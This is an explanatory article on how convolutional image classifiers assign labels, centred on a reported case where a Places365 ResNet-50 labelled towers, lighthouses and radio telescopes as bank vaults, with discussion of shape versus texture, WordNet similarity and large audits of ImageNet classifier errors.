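# Image classifiers that confuse objects of similar shape: why towers and telescopes were labelled as bank vaults

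## How an image classifier chooses a label, and what shape, texture and meaning refer to

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a label from a list, such as "beach", "beagle" or "bank vault". People use classifiers to tag social media pictures and analyse medical scans, for example. Developers collect photographs that people have already labelled, and a training procedure adjusts the program until its answers match those labels as often as possible. Because the developers write no rules for telling a beach from a bank vault, researchers have to work out afterwards what the program relies on, often from its mistakes. In *Toward a Realistic Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Recalcati, Garcea and colleagues (2024) reported that a scene classifier labelled towers, lighthouses and telescopes as bank vaults, which they attributed to the objects' round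 shape.

### From pixels to one score per label

Much of the research on such errors concerns convolutional neural networks (CNNs). A CNN receives a photograph as a grid of numbers, three per pixel, for red, green and blue. Its basic component is the filter, a small grid of weights, say 5 by 5, that slides across the picture. At each position, the network multiplies the weights by the numbers underneath and adds up the products. The sum is large where the picture matches the pattern in the weights, for instance where dark changes to light from left to right. The network stores the sums in a new grid called the feature map.

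A filter uses the same weights at every position, so one that detects an edge in one corner detects it in the others too. This also greatly reduces the arithmetic. For a black-and-white picture of 100 by 100 pixels, a 5-by-5 filter needs 25 weights, while a unit connected to every pixel would need 10,000.

Each layer holds many filters, and the next layer's filters slide over the feature maps they produce. Between layers, pooling shrinks the maps, commonly by keeping only the largest value in each 2-by-2 block, which discards some detail about exactly where a pattern was. *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (Baker, Lu and colleagues, 2018) describes how, as a result, early layers work on very local regions, while a node deep in the network takes input from an area large enough to capture relations between distant parts of an object. Whether a trained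 network uses those relations is disputed.

The last layer has a set of weights for each label. It multiplies the features it receives by these weights and adds up the results to get the label's logit, a raw score that can be any number, positive or negative.

The network's weights start random. For each training photograph, the training procedure calculates the probability the network gave to the correct label, then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have raised that probability. Baker and colleagues point out that nothing in this procedure favours one kind of visual evidence over another. Texture and shape usually go together in natural photographs, so a network can learn to name the object from either.

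ImageNet is one of two collections that supply the photographs for much of this work. Its most used version has 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes, mostly objects and animals, according to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for ImageNet*. The classes range from the tench (a fish) to the lighthouse and the combination lock, and each is an entry in WordNet, a dictionary of concepts. WordNet groups words with the same meaning into "synsets" and links the synsets by relations such as "is a kind of". It has more than 100,000 synsets, most of them nouns.

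The other collection sorts photographs by the kind of place they show. In *Places*, Zhou, Lapedriza and colleagues (2018) paid online workers to check the images one scene name at a time. The standard version, Places365, has 365 classes and 1,803,460 training images. Its list of places came from MIT CSAIL's older *SUN database*, where "bank vault" is listed between "bank indoor" and "banquet hall".

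### Why there is always an answer

Logits are awkward to read, so the network converts them into probabilities with a formula called softmax. For a list of K labels with logits l₁ to l_K, the probability of label i is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{l_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{l_j}}$$

The exponential makes every score positive and stretches the gaps between them, and the division makes the results add up to 1. The classifier then returns the label with the highest probability. This kind of model is called a closed-set classifier. Its list of labels has no "none of these" option, so it divides all of the probability among the listed labels, whatever the photograph shows.

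Suppose someone gives a scene classifier a photograph of a radio telescope's dish, but none of its four labels fits. The columns below show invented logits, first for that photograph and then for one of an actual vault door.

| Label | Logit for the radio dish (invented) | Logit for a real vault door (invented) | Probability, both photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| bank vault | −1 | 9 | 92.0% |
| bedroom | −4 | 6 | 4.6% |
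| beach | −5 | 5 | 1.7% |
| forest path | −5 | 5 | 1.7% |

For the dish, the exponentials of the four logits are about 0.368, 0.018, 0.007 and 0.007. They add up to 0.400, and 0.368 divided by 0.400 is 0.92. The dish scores poorly on every label, the vault door scores well on every label, and the probabilities come out identical. Adding the same amount to all the logits multiplies the top and the bottom of the fraction by the same factor, which cancels. So 92% here means only that "bank vault" is well ahead of three worse candidates. (Some methods for flagging unfamiliar images go back to the raw logits for this reason.)

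The classifier must choose a label from a closed list, but its confidence in that label can be low. With four labels and equal logits, each label would get 25%. Confidence is high only when the best label's logit is well above the rest. This can happen because objects with that label share a feature with the picture, such as a round outline, that objects with the other labels lack.

Real networks make both sorts of error even when the right label is available. Given a photograph of a chalet, one of Zhou and colleagues' networks gave no label a high probability. Its top guesses were ski resort (0.141), ice floe (0.129) and igloo (0.114), and "chalet" was not in the top five. It labelled a classroom "locker room" with a probability of 0.585 and gave "classroom" only 0.033. Over the whole Places365 test set, the same network's first guess was right about 55% of the time, and the right label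 was among its top five guesses 85% of the time. Some of the errors come from the labels themselves. While building the collection, Zhou and colleagues found 53 pairs of categories that their human workers mixed up, such as pond and lake, and they consider the top-five figure the more suitable measure.

### Shape and texture on a vault door

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, define shape as the information in spatial arrangement and structural contours. This includes both the object's outline (global shape) and the form of its parts (local shape). They define texture as repetitive pattern and fine surface detail, and treat colour as separate from both.

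In a photograph of a round steel vault door taken from the front, the global shape is the full circle of the rim and the layout of the parts inside it: a spoked wheel in the middle, bolts spaced around the edge, and a heavy hinge to one side. The local shape consists of short pieces of contour, such as a few centimetres of curved rim or the angle where a spoke meets the hub, without any information about how the pieces fit together. The texture is that of brushed steel, with fine parallel scratches.

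Cutting the photograph of the vault door into large tiles and shuffling them removes the circle but keeps most of the arcs and all of the steel. Smaller tiles start to break up the arcs as well. Burgert and colleagues used this method, with a 3-by-3 grid to disrupt global shape and a 6-by-6 grid to disrupt local shape. Filing the rim into tiny saw teeth would have the opposite effect, changing almost every short stretch of the contour while leaving the door plainly a disc from a few steps back. *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* describes similar tests on silhouettes, including one that scrambled an object's parts so that it lost its global shape but kept many of its local edges.

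The word "round" can mean that the whole outline closes into a circle, or that the picture contains many curved edges. A classifier that responds only to curved edges would make many of the same mistakes as one that registers circles, so an observer could not easily tell the two apart from a list of errors.

Shape and texture overlap in an image's pixels. Gaussian blur is a standard way to remove texture, but it also softens outlines. When Burgert and colleagues measured its effect on 800 photographs, their texture score fell to 0.35 of its original value and their shape score fell to 0.66. Measures of shape can also drop when the shape hasn't changed. In *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that moving an image five pixels sideways lowered these measures substantially. The measures compare edges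 position by position, so a shifted outline lowers the score as a damaged one would.

### Likeness in looks and likeness in kind

A dish and a vault door are similar in shape but not in meaning. Semantic similarity is likeness in what two things are. Researchers often measure it with WordNet by counting the links on the shortest path between two concepts and converting the count into a score that is higher for shorter paths. The simplest such score is the inverse of the path length, which Recalcati and colleagues averaged with two other path-based measures when they matched ImageNet classes to scenes. *Inspecting Training Dynamics of Similarity Development in Supervised Vision Networks* (2025) uses a version that ranges from 0 to 1.

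Visual similarity is how alike two things look, and there is less agreement on what to measure. Zhou and colleagues call it subjective and loose because two pictures can resemble each other in their objects, layout or style of decoration. But when they asked online workers to pick the most similar pair of photographs from a set, different workers gave consistent answers.

Two objects can be similar in appearance without being similar in meaning, and vice versa. *Unsupervised Learning on Neural Network Outputs* (2015) gives the example of a soccer ball and a football helmet, which look alike but are far apart in WordNet. A radio telescope and a ship captain's brass telescope are both telescopes, but the first is a huge bowl and the second is a narrow tube.

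The study in the soccer-ball example computed visual similarity from a network's own outputs, by comparing the patterns of scores that go with each class. This is a good way to describe the network, but it can't show that networks confuse things because they look alike, since whatever the network tends to confuse will count as looking alike. A fair test needs a separate measure of visual similarity, such as one based on human judgement or on the pixels.

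Visual and semantic similarity usually agree. Cats, for example, look like other cats. *Not just a matter of semantics* (2018) compared five measures of each and found a relationship between them beyond the fact that different classes look different. It also found that the semantic measures agreed with one another better than the visual ones did. Because the two similarities overlap, most errors don't show which one a network relied on. A network that labels one breed of terrier as another could be relying on either, and only pairs like the ball and the helmet can separate them.

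The WordNet path between "bed" and "bedroom" is longer than their everyday connection suggests, because a bed is a piece of furniture and a bedroom is a room. Yet "bedroom" is a sensible label for a photograph of a bed. Recalcati and colleagues found that the common WordNet measures capture such links between objects and scenes poorly. A low similarity score alone is therefore weak evidence that a label was absurd.

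### Two ways for a photograph to be unfamiliar

Classifiers in use are given images that differ from their training data, which is called distribution shift. In one form, the classes are the same but the images come from a different source, as when a classifier trained to label bedrooms is given photographs of bedrooms from another country, camera or website. Zhou and colleagues measured a mild case. They took 88 scene categories shared by Places, SUN and ImageNet and trained a simple classifier on each collection, using features from a CNN. On photographs from Places, the classifier trained on Places was correct 54.2% of the time, compared with 44.6% for the one trained on ImageNet and 37.0% for the one trained on SUN. Places is also the largest of the three, which helps, but with equal numbers of training images, training on the same collection as the test images still gave the best accuracy.

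In the other form, the picture shows something the list has no label for, like the radio dish above. Recalcati and colleagues call this semantic shift and the first kind domain shift. "Out-of-distribution", or OOD, is the general term for images outside what the training data covered, but researchers often use it specifically for semantic shift.

Accuracy is a reasonable measure under domain shift, because a right answer exists and an error means the classifier missed it. Under semantic shift, accuracy is zero by definition, so it is more informative to look at which wrong label the classifier chooses. When a Places365 classifier labelled an ImageNet photograph of a mountain tent "campsite", it failed to match the ImageNet label but gave an answer that most users would accept. Most users would reject "bank vault" for a lighthouse, but accuracy counts both answers as wrong.

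### Other kinds of classifier

CNNs are now one of several kinds of image classifier. A vision transformer divides the image into patches and can combine information from all of them in its first layer, whereas a CNN starts with small neighbourhoods and combines information from larger areas in later layers. Other models, such as OpenAI's CLIP, learn from images paired with text and score a photograph against written labels. A user can change these labels without retraining the model, but a program that simply returns the best match must still choose from the user's list.

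Findings about one family of models may not hold for another. When Jiang and colleagues blurred and warped photographs, the transformers they tested generally kept more of their accuracy than the CNNs did. Burgert and colleagues found that models trained with text were the most similar to people in how they handled missing cues. The scene classifier that returned "bank vault" was a ResNet-50, a widely used CNN.

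## One network's wrong labels: towers, lighthouses and telescopes as bank vaults

Recalcati and colleagues found the bank-vault labels in a preliminary check. They mainly wanted to compare methods for rejecting photographs that a classifier has no good label for. Before doing so, they looked at which labels an ordinary scene classifier gives to unfamiliar photographs, and whether its mistakes follow a pattern. Their work grew out of a project on profile pictures from social networks, where users post whatever they like. They first presented the results at a data science conference in Thessaloniki in October 2023.

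Many of the mistakes were reasonable, but the ones involving bank vaults were not. The paper covers them in half a sentence: "towers, lighthouses and telescopes are all classified bank vault due to their round shape". It gives no count of these errors and includes none of the photographs, so the reliability of the claim depends on how the team reached it.

### From predictions to a graph

The classifier was a ready-made ResNet-50 with the 365 labels of Places365. The team gave it photographs from the Places365 validation set, ImageNet, and SUN397, a 397-class version of the SUN database that shares 294 classes with Places365. They used half the photographs to tune the rejection methods and the other half to test them. Each half had 18,250 photographs from Places365, 54,381 from SUN397 and 75,232 from ImageNet.

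They then drew the network's predictions as a directed graph, a set of points joined by arrows. Each point is a class in one of the collections, so "lighthouse" in SUN397 and "lighthouse" in Places365 are separate points. An arrow runs from class a to class b if the network labelled at least one photograph of a as b. The arrow's weight reflects how often that happened. The three collections have 1,762 classes in total, and the full graph had 1,760 points and 41,397 arrows.

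That is an average of 23 or 24 arrows per point. This is less chaotic than it sounds, because a single misclassified photograph is enough to create an arrow, and scene classifiers make many errors on familiar material too.

To make the graph readable, the team reduced it to 989 points and 1,022 arrows, about 2.5% of the original arrows. They removed arrows from a class to itself, arrows between classes with the same name in different collections, arrows that started from Places365's own photographs, and links between images that plainly belonged to the listed scenes. They also removed arrows with low weights, then any points left without arrows.

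The bank-vault group was still there after the cut at low weights, so it probably comes from more than one odd photograph per class. That makes the finding more believable, although the paper doesn't give the cut-off.

Deleting the same-name arrows has the opposite effect, because it hides correct answers. Suppose the network saw 25 lighthouse photographs from ImageNet and labelled 20 of them "lighthouse", four "bank vault" and one "water tower". (The split is invented, but ImageNet supplied 25 photographs per half for each class that the team matched to a scene.) Pruning would remove the arrow for the 20 correct answers because both ends have the same name. It would probably also remove the arrow to "water tower", because one photograph is a low weight. The pruned graph would then show lighthouses labelled only as bank vaults, even though the network had labelled 80% of them correctly.

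So "all" in the paper's sentence could mean a handful of photographs in each class or nearly every one. The weights in the full graph would show which. Recalcati and colleagues wrote that they would release the graph along with the photographs, but the dataset's public page, Grains Politecnico's *FACETS_Datasets*, gives no counts for the graph. The page lists 1.03 million rows in two halves of 513,000. The images in the paper's seven test sets add up to the same number, so the rows are probably photographs, not arrows. Someone with those photographs and the same network could redo the count.

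### Reasonable mistakes in the same graph

Some of the strongest arrows that survived the pruning linked two names for the same class, so they weren't mistakes. "Shoe shop" in one collection pointed to "shoe_shop" in another, and the team's name-matching program treated them as different classes because of the underscore. "Home theater" had the same problem. Differences in wording or spelling also separated two versions of "office cubicle" and two of "carrousel".

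Other arrows linked things to the places where people find them. In one prominent cluster, arrows from land animals pointed mostly to "veterinarian's office" and those from aquatic animals to "underwater, ocean deep". Others pointed to watering hole, tundra, rainforest, aquarium or pet shop, and the scene often matched the species' habitat.

The network's labels for pets were less convincing. It labelled most dogs and other domestic animals as a veterinarian's office or a kennel, even though people usually photograph them in a house or garden. Recalcati and colleagues suspect that the network largely ignores the background when a picture contains a pet. They think this could come from the training data, Places365, where pets appear far more often in photographs of veterinarian's offices than in other classes. They don't report how many pets they found in each class. But if nearly every dog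 in the training photographs is at the vet's, a dog is good evidence for "veterinarian's office", and training will give it a large weight.

The team explained the bank vault labels differently, by how the objects looked. The two explanations are compatible, because a round outline could only make the network more likely to answer "bank vault" if round things were more common in the bank-vault training photographs than in those of other classes, just as pets were more common in the photographs taken at the vet's.

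### How close WordNet places a tower and a bank vault

Recalcati and colleagues also scored how near each predicted label was in meaning to the true one. They used the average of two WordNet measures, known as Path and Wu-Palmer:

$$\text{Path}(a,b)=\frac{1}{1+d(a,b)} \qquad \text{WuPalmer}(a,b)=\frac{2\times\text{depth}(c)}{\text{depth}(a)+\text{depth}(b)}$$

Here d is the number of links on the shortest route between concepts a and b, and c is the most specific concept that includes both. Depth counts levels down from the top of WordNet, where "entity" is level 1. Both measures equal 1 when a and b are the same concept. The 1 in the first denominator is the usual convention and avoids dividing by zero in that case. The team dropped a third measure, Leacock-Chodorow, from this part of the work because it has no fixed upper limit and could have dominated the average.

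A tower and a bank vault are closer on this scale than one might expect. In WordNet, a tower is a kind of structure. A bank vault is a kind of strongroom, which is a kind of room, which is a kind of area (meaning part of a building), which is a kind of structure. The route between them has five links, one up from the tower and four down to the vault, so Path is 1/6, or 0.17. "Structure" is at level 6, "tower" at level 7 and "bank vault" at level 10, so Wu-Palmer is 12/17, or 0.71, and the average of the two measures is 0.44.

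The same calculation for a bed and a bedroom gives a lower score. The first concept that includes both is "artifact", at level 5. Nine links separate the two, and the average is 0.31.

| Pair | Links between them | Path | Wu-Palmer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tower, bank vault | 5 | 0.17 | 0.71 | 0.44 |
| lighthouse, bank vault | 6 | 0.14 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| bed, bedroom | 9 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.31 |

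The study's own figures for these pairs may differ slightly, because the team matched some Places365 labels to WordNet by hand. But a classifier that labelled a tower "bank vault" would still score better than one that labelled a bed "bedroom", though most people would consider "bedroom" the better answer. Telescopes are further from vaults than towers are, because WordNet classes them as instruments. The team used sensible human judgement when they described the bank-vault group as unrelated concepts, and they would not have reached that conclusion from these scores.

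This also affects a broader result. On average, the network's labels for SUN397 photographs were closer in meaning to the true ones than its labels for ImageNet photographs. This is unsurprising, since SUN397 and Places365 are both lists of scenes. Indoor and man-made scenes such as "conference room" also did better than natural ones. Recalcati and colleagues suggest that landscapes are harder to label because a single photograph can contain hills, sky and forest. That is plausible, but WordNet may account for some of the gap. It groups rooms and buildings under "structure", so a wrong label for one can still score fairly well.

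### Why a scene network responds to objects

Zhou and colleagues found that their network, trained to name places, had also learned to detect objects, though one might expect such a network to rely on the general layout of a picture, such as walls, horizon and sky. They compared two networks with the same design, an early CNN called AlexNet, one trained on ImageNet's objects and the other on Places.

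They gave both networks 100,000 photographs that neither had seen in training. For each unit (one of the network's filters), they recorded its strongest response to each photograph and picked the three with the highest values. They then marked the region of each of the three that produced the response, to see what the unit was reacting to. The method comes from an earlier paper by the same group, *Object detectors emerge in deep scene CNNs*.

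In both networks, units in the first layers responded to edges and textures, and units in later layers responded to larger and more recognisable things. The networks differed most in the last convolutional layer, the fifth, where the ImageNet network had more units for parts of objects, such as the heads of dogs and people, and the Places network had more for beds, chairs and buildings.

Each training photograph was labelled only with the name of its scene, not with the objects in it, such as beds. But a unit that responds to beds makes it easier to tell a bedroom from a kitchen, so the training procedure strengthens it. The last layer then gives that unit a large weight for "bedroom", so a bed raises the score for "bedroom" even in a photograph of a field.

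One of the failures that Zhou and colleagues published looks like a case of this. Their network labelled a photograph of people camping in a junkyard "campsite", with a probability of 0.306. They attributed the error to an unusual activity for the scene, and the tents alone could explain it.

But a scene network learns some kinds of object better than others. The same team trained a simple classifier on the features that each AlexNet had learned. On Caltech101, a collection of object photographs, the features from the Places365 network gave 66.4% accuracy and those from the ImageNet network gave 87.7%. On SUN397, a collection of scenes, the Places365 features did better, with 56.1% against 42.6%. Training on scenes does little to produce a detector for something like a radio telescope, since no label on the list depends on it. A photograph of a radio telescope will still activate whichever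 detectors it matches, and these may be detectors for parts of a vault door.

One way to look for such a detector is to generate artificial pictures that produce the highest possible score for a given label, as Zhou and colleagues did using a second network. Their picture for "bus station" showed buses on a road, and the one for "campsite" showed tents among trees. A picture for "bank vault" could show whether the network responds to a whole round door or just a patch of curved steel, but none appears to have been published.

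A simpler option is a class activation map, which combines the last feature maps using the weights for one label and displays the result as a heat map over the photograph. The software released with the Places365 networks already produces these maps. For a lighthouse labelled "bank vault", the map would show whether the score came from the lantern room, the wall or the sky. It would not show what the network had detected there, but it would rule out some of the candidates.

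### What else could explain the bank vaults

Recalcati and colleagues thought it "very likely" that unrelated concepts were grouped together because they looked similar, and gave the round shape as the reason for this group. They inferred this from the list of classes and didn't alter the photographs to see whether the label changed, as researchers do in controlled experiments on shape and texture.

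Roundness could explain the telescope errors. ImageNet's only telescope class is "radio telescope, radio reflector", and MIT CSAIL's list of scenes has observatories but no telescopes, so the paper's telescopes are almost certainly radio dishes. From the front, a dish is a disc with struts that meet near the middle, much like a vault door with its wheel.

A typical lighthouse is a tapering cylinder, which from the side looks like a tall strip with straight edges. It looks like a circle only from directly above or from inside, looking up the stairwell. The same is true of round towers, and many towers are square. A water tower's tank can be a ball or a disc, but the paper doesn't specify which towers it means. If the network were responding to a circular outline, it should label radio dishes "bank vault" much more often than lighthouses. The missing counts would show whether it does.

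Short arcs fit the whole group better. A lighthouse has a curved railing around the lantern room, often a domed roof, and sometimes painted bands that curve with the wall, while a dish has a curved rim. The network could therefore be confusing all of these with vault doors based on local shape alone.

The objects' surfaces could also matter. Vault doors are steel, and so are many water tanks and radio dishes. Most lighthouses are painted stone or brick, which counts against this explanation, but some are iron, and smooth white paint can shine like metal. Comparing the labels for stone and iron lighthouses would be an easy first test.

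Another possibility is the way people frame the photographs. ImageNet is a collection of objects, so its pictures often have one large thing in the middle. Most Places365 classes are rooms, streets and landscapes, where no single object fills the view. Photographs of bank vaults may be an exception, if many of them show the door from the front. The network could then have learned to associate "bank vault" with one big man-made object and little else in the picture, which also describes a lighthouse against a clear sky. MIT CSAIL lists the bank vault among indoor scenes, and towers and lighthouses among outdoor ones, so this would help explain why the network chose an indoor label for things that normally stand outdoors. One test would use photographs of the same lighthouse from further away, with more coast around it. If framing is the cause, the "bank vault" label should disappear. But the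 lighthouse's curves would also be smaller in those photographs, so the test would need a second set in which the lighthouse stays large and only the background changes.

A missing label can explain why the network mislabelled the telescopes, but not the towers and lighthouses. Places365 has no label for a radio dish, so any label the network gave one would be wrong, though that doesn't explain why it gave "bank vault" rather than, say, "wind farm". Towers and lighthouses have their own labels. Zhou and colleagues list both, along with water towers, among the 88 scene classes that Places shares with SUN and ImageNet. The earlier 205-class version of Places had at least 5,000 photographs of each, and the minimum for a class in Places365 was 4,000. When the network labelled a lighthouse "bank vault", it gave the correct label a lower score.

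That leaves the training data. A surplus of bank vault photographs is unlikely to be the cause, because each Places365 class has between 3,068 and 5,000 training photographs. Even if bank vaults were the largest class and lighthouses the smallest, there would be only 1.6 times as many photographs of vaults.

The content of the photographs is a more likely cause, as it was with the pets. Zhou and colleagues collected candidates by searching online for images using each scene's name and adjectives such as "messy" or "sunny", then paid people to check the results. For classes that were still short of pictures, they used an earlier network to rank the leftover candidates and sent people only those that scored above 0.8 for that class. If "bank vault" was one of these classes, the extra photographs would have been ones that a CNN already scored highly as vaults, and these may well have shown round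 steel doors. The class would then contain fewer vaults that look like ordinary rooms lined with deposit boxes, and the next network would be more likely to identify vaults by their round doors.

Someone could check this by counting the round doors in the bank-vault training photographs. Training the network again would also be useful. Recalcati and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one model, and because training starts from random weights, a second ResNet-50 trained on the same photographs might label lighthouses as something other than bank vaults.

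## Large audits of classifier errors: shared looks or shared meaning

Collecting mistakes from many classifiers and sorting them by type is one way to find out whether the bank-vault labels are typical. The largest such efforts used ImageNet, so they cover objects and animals more than scenes. If classifiers often group things by appearance alone, a good share of the mistakes should be confusions between things that look alike but differ in kind.

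### Sorting mistakes by hand

In *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022), Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues reviewed all 676 apparent mistakes that a large vision transformer made on about 20,000 ImageNet photographs. A panel of five people decided that 298 weren't clear mistakes, because the network's label was right or debatable, or because ImageNet's own label was wrong. In one case, the network had labelled a yellow car as a taxi. The panel confirmed this by using a bridge in the background to identify the city, then looking up its taxis.

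The panel sorted the other 378 into four types. Most were "fine-grained" errors between two similar classes, such as a wall clock labelled "sundial". In some, the object had no label in ImageNet and the network gave it the label of a similar object, as with a chinchilla labelled "hamster". Others came from spurious correlations, where the network predicted something that wasn't in the picture but often appears in such surroundings. The rest involved unusual examples of a class, such as a stove labelled "hamper".

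The panel also rated about 40% of the 378 errors as major, meaning that someone who knew the classes would find them obviously wrong. One is a lot like the bank-vault error. The network labelled some pieces of dough "jigsaw puzzle", and they were shaped a bit like jigsaw pieces.

However, none of the four types is reserved for objects that only look alike. A reviewer could count a lighthouse labelled "bank vault" as an unusual lighthouse or as a spurious correlation. The panel's percentages therefore can't be used to calculate the share of errors caused by similar looks.

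### Sorting the errors of 962 models

Reviewing errors by hand is too slow for more than a few models. Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, wrote a program that applies similar categories automatically, and ran it on 962 models. It checks each error against six explanations, in this order:

1. The two classes overlap. ImageNet has a class for "tusker" (any animal with tusks), so the program accepts "tusker" for an African elephant.
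2. The photograph shows several things, and the model named one that ImageNet's single label leaves out, such as the barn behind an ox.
3. The predicted and true labels belong to the same group of similar classes, as with a French horn labelled "cornet". The team put together 161 of these groups by hand.
4. The photograph shows something that has no ImageNet label but resembles the predicted class.
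5. The photograph is on Vasudevan and colleagues' list of unusual examples.
6. The predicted label and a true label often occur together in other photographs. A picture of a person in a ski mask in the Alps, labelled "ski" although no skis are visible, is an error of this type.

The program checks the explanations from least to most severe and stops at the first one that fits. Errors that fit none are "model failures". The first two steps remove answers that were actually acceptable, and the remaining figures are shares of the errors that are left.

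Confusion between similar classes accounts for up to 88% of the errors on photographs of organisms and up to 50% of those on artifacts (man-made objects). Things that ImageNet has no label for are a bigger problem among artifacts. The team suggests that this is because ImageNet's labels cover the animals in its photographs better than the objects, and because pictures of objects are often cluttered. In the best models, spurious correlations account for up to 15% of the errors on artifacts. Unusual examples account for at most about 2% of all errors.

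The unexplained failures make up a smaller share of the errors in more accurate models. For artifacts, the share falls slowly until a model reaches about 93% accuracy (counting any correct label), then falls roughly three times as fast. In the best models, about 15% of the errors are unexplained. Models with the same accuracy have similar rates of unexplained failures regardless of size, though those trained on more images do somewhat better.

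These trends matter for the bank vault errors because the network that made them was a ResNet-50, an older and weaker design. When Vasudevan and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, it scored 84.8% on a similar measure. That is well below the point where the failures start to fall quickly, so odd errors probably make up a larger share of such a network's mistakes than of a recent model's.

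Peychev and colleagues checked the program against the panel's decisions on the 378 errors:

| Type of error | Panel | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Similar classes | 242 (64%) | 224 (59%) |
| No label for the object | 54 (14%) | 49 (13%) |
| Unusual example | 30 (8%) | 12 (3%) |
| Spurious correlation | 52 (14%) | 31 (8%) |
| Unexplained | 0 | 62 (16%) |

The totals are close, and the program agreed with the panel on 73% of the errors it could explain. It did much worse on spurious correlations. Of the 52 the panel found, the program put only seven in the same category and left 23 unexplained.

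It's unclear how the program would classify a bank-vault error. Suppose ImageNet had a "bank vault" class and a model gave that label to a lighthouse. The two are unlikely to be in the same group of similar classes or to appear together in many photographs, so the program should record a failure, but step 4 could classify the error first. In that step, the program finds the ten training photographs that CLIP rates as most similar to the picture. If one of them belongs to the predicted group, CLIP chooses a name for the object from a list based on the predicted label and its relatives in WordNet. The list for "bank vault" would include "strongroom" and "room" but not "lighthouse", so CLIP would have to choose another name. If that name wasn't an ImageNet class, the program would record a minor error.

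The unexplained share probably includes many errors unlike the bank vault labels, and it can miss similar ones in which a shared look misled both the model and CLIP. It is therefore not a count of errors caused by a shared look.

### Audits of newer models

Many of the models in these audits are now several years old. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested chatbot-style models that accept images, including OpenAI's GPT-4o from 2024 and the more recent Qwen3-VL. They first had people relabel 31,250 ImageNet photographs from 625 classes. About 38% of the photographs needed more than one label, and 4% showed nothing from ImageNet's list of classes.

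The corrected labels raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 76.4% to 82.4%. EVA-02, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet's own labels, stayed at about 90%. So poor labels caused some of the newer models' apparent weakness.

In a study mainly about accuracy, Kisel and colleagues gave the newer models multiple-choice questions with one right answer and three wrong ones. Accuracy was 10–15% lower when the wrong answers came from classes that EVA-02 tends to confuse with the right one than when they were random. Models trained in very different ways therefore confuse some of the same classes.

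Models can also make related mistakes on the same photograph. Human annotators labelled one photograph "T-shirt", "sunglasses" and "bubble", but GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL identified a scuba diver, and EVA-02 and two other models gave the label "snorkel". The bubble and sunglasses might well look like diving gear, but so might other things in the picture.

*Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026) covers systems that describe pictures in sentences. It separates failing to detect an object, naming it wrongly, and recognising it but leaving it out of the description. Calling a lighthouse a bank vault or a water tower would be a naming error in both cases, so these categories don't separate errors caused by similar looks from errors caused by similar meaning either.

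### Why most confusions fit both explanations

Errors between similar classes are the largest category in both ImageNet audits, but they are the least useful for telling whether shared looks or shared meaning caused the confusion. Peychev and colleagues grouped classes that were similar in meaning and that an untrained person could reasonably confuse. Two dog breeds meet both conditions, so either explanation fits a mix-up between them.

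Vasudevan and colleagues compared their error categories with distance in WordNet. When the true and predicted classes shared a parent, 81% of the errors were fine-grained, compared with 54% when the nearest shared ancestor was two levels further up. The panel's judgments sometimes differed from WordNet distance. For example, the panel considered a goblet and a vase similar, although they are four levels from a shared ancestor.

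In 2011, Deselaers and Ferrari found a positive correlation between visual similarity and similarity in meaning on ImageNet, according to *Not just a matter of semantics*. In that later study, Brust and Denzler measured the relationship on CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes, because ImageNet would have taken too much computing time. They used rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures put all the pairs of classes in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

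The correlation between visual and semantic similarity was 0.23, only a little higher than the 0.17 found when semantic similarity was replaced with a yes or no for whether the two classes were the same. (The comparison included each class paired with itself.) The two measures differed most for forests and animals. The photographs looked similar because the animals often stood in front of trees, but forests and deer are far apart in WordNet.

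They then compared both kinds of similarity with the mistakes of five small CNNs. How often the networks confused two classes had a correlation of 0.39 with semantic similarity and 0.21 with visual similarity. This seems to suggest that networks group things more by what they are than by how they look.

But the visual measures were crude. Two of them compared pictures pixel by pixel, so they were sensitive to small shifts in position. The five visual measures had an average correlation of 0.17 with one another, compared with 0.89 for the semantic ones. A measure that is mostly noise will correlate weakly with everything, including a network's errors. One of the five was also the networks' own confusions. Brust and Denzler left it out when they compared visual similarity with the networks' errors, but they included it in the 0.23 figure, which it may have raised.

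*A Visual Embedding for the Unsupervised Extraction of Abstract Semantics* (2015) found a stronger relationship between looks and meaning on ImageNet itself. For each of the 1,000 classes, it ranked the other 999 by visual similarity and again by WordNet similarity. Most correlations between the two rankings were between 0.4 and 0.6. The visual ranking came from a neural network's numerical summaries of the pictures, though, so it isn't an independent measure of looks.

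The figure for ImageNet probably depends heavily on how one measures visual similarity. None of these correlations is close to 1, so many pairs of classes must be similar in looks but not in meaning, or the reverse.

### Tricycles, bicycles and circles

In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) built ImageNet-A, a test set that leaves out many of the ambiguous pairs. They chose 200 ImageNet classes that are different enough that confusing them is a serious mistake. They argued that confusing a Norwich terrier with a Norfolk terrier is much less informative about a classifier than confusing a Persian cat with a candle.

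The team downloaded photographs of these classes from sites such as Flickr and iNaturalist and ran ten crops of each through two versions of ResNet-50. They discarded a photograph if either network got any crop right or gave the correct label a probability above 15%. They then picked out clear pictures by hand. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, both networks misclassified 8,925, and 80 made the final set. The whole set has 7,500 photographs, and the team estimated that people label about 90% of them correctly.

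Hendrycks and colleagues looked through tens of thousands of candidate images and described several kinds of mistake. In one, the networks applied a class label to things that share a simple visual feature with that class. They labelled bicycles and circles "tricycle", and keyboards and calculators "digital clock". Thin lines spreading from a centre could also be labelled "harvestman", a long-legged relative of spiders.

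The circles are the closest parallel to the bank vaults. A tricycle is similar to a bicycle in both looks and meaning, but a plain circle shares only the shape of the bicycle's wheels. As with the bank vaults, the team mentioned noticing this but gave no count of how often it happened. The networks could also have been responding to curved edges rather than whole circles.

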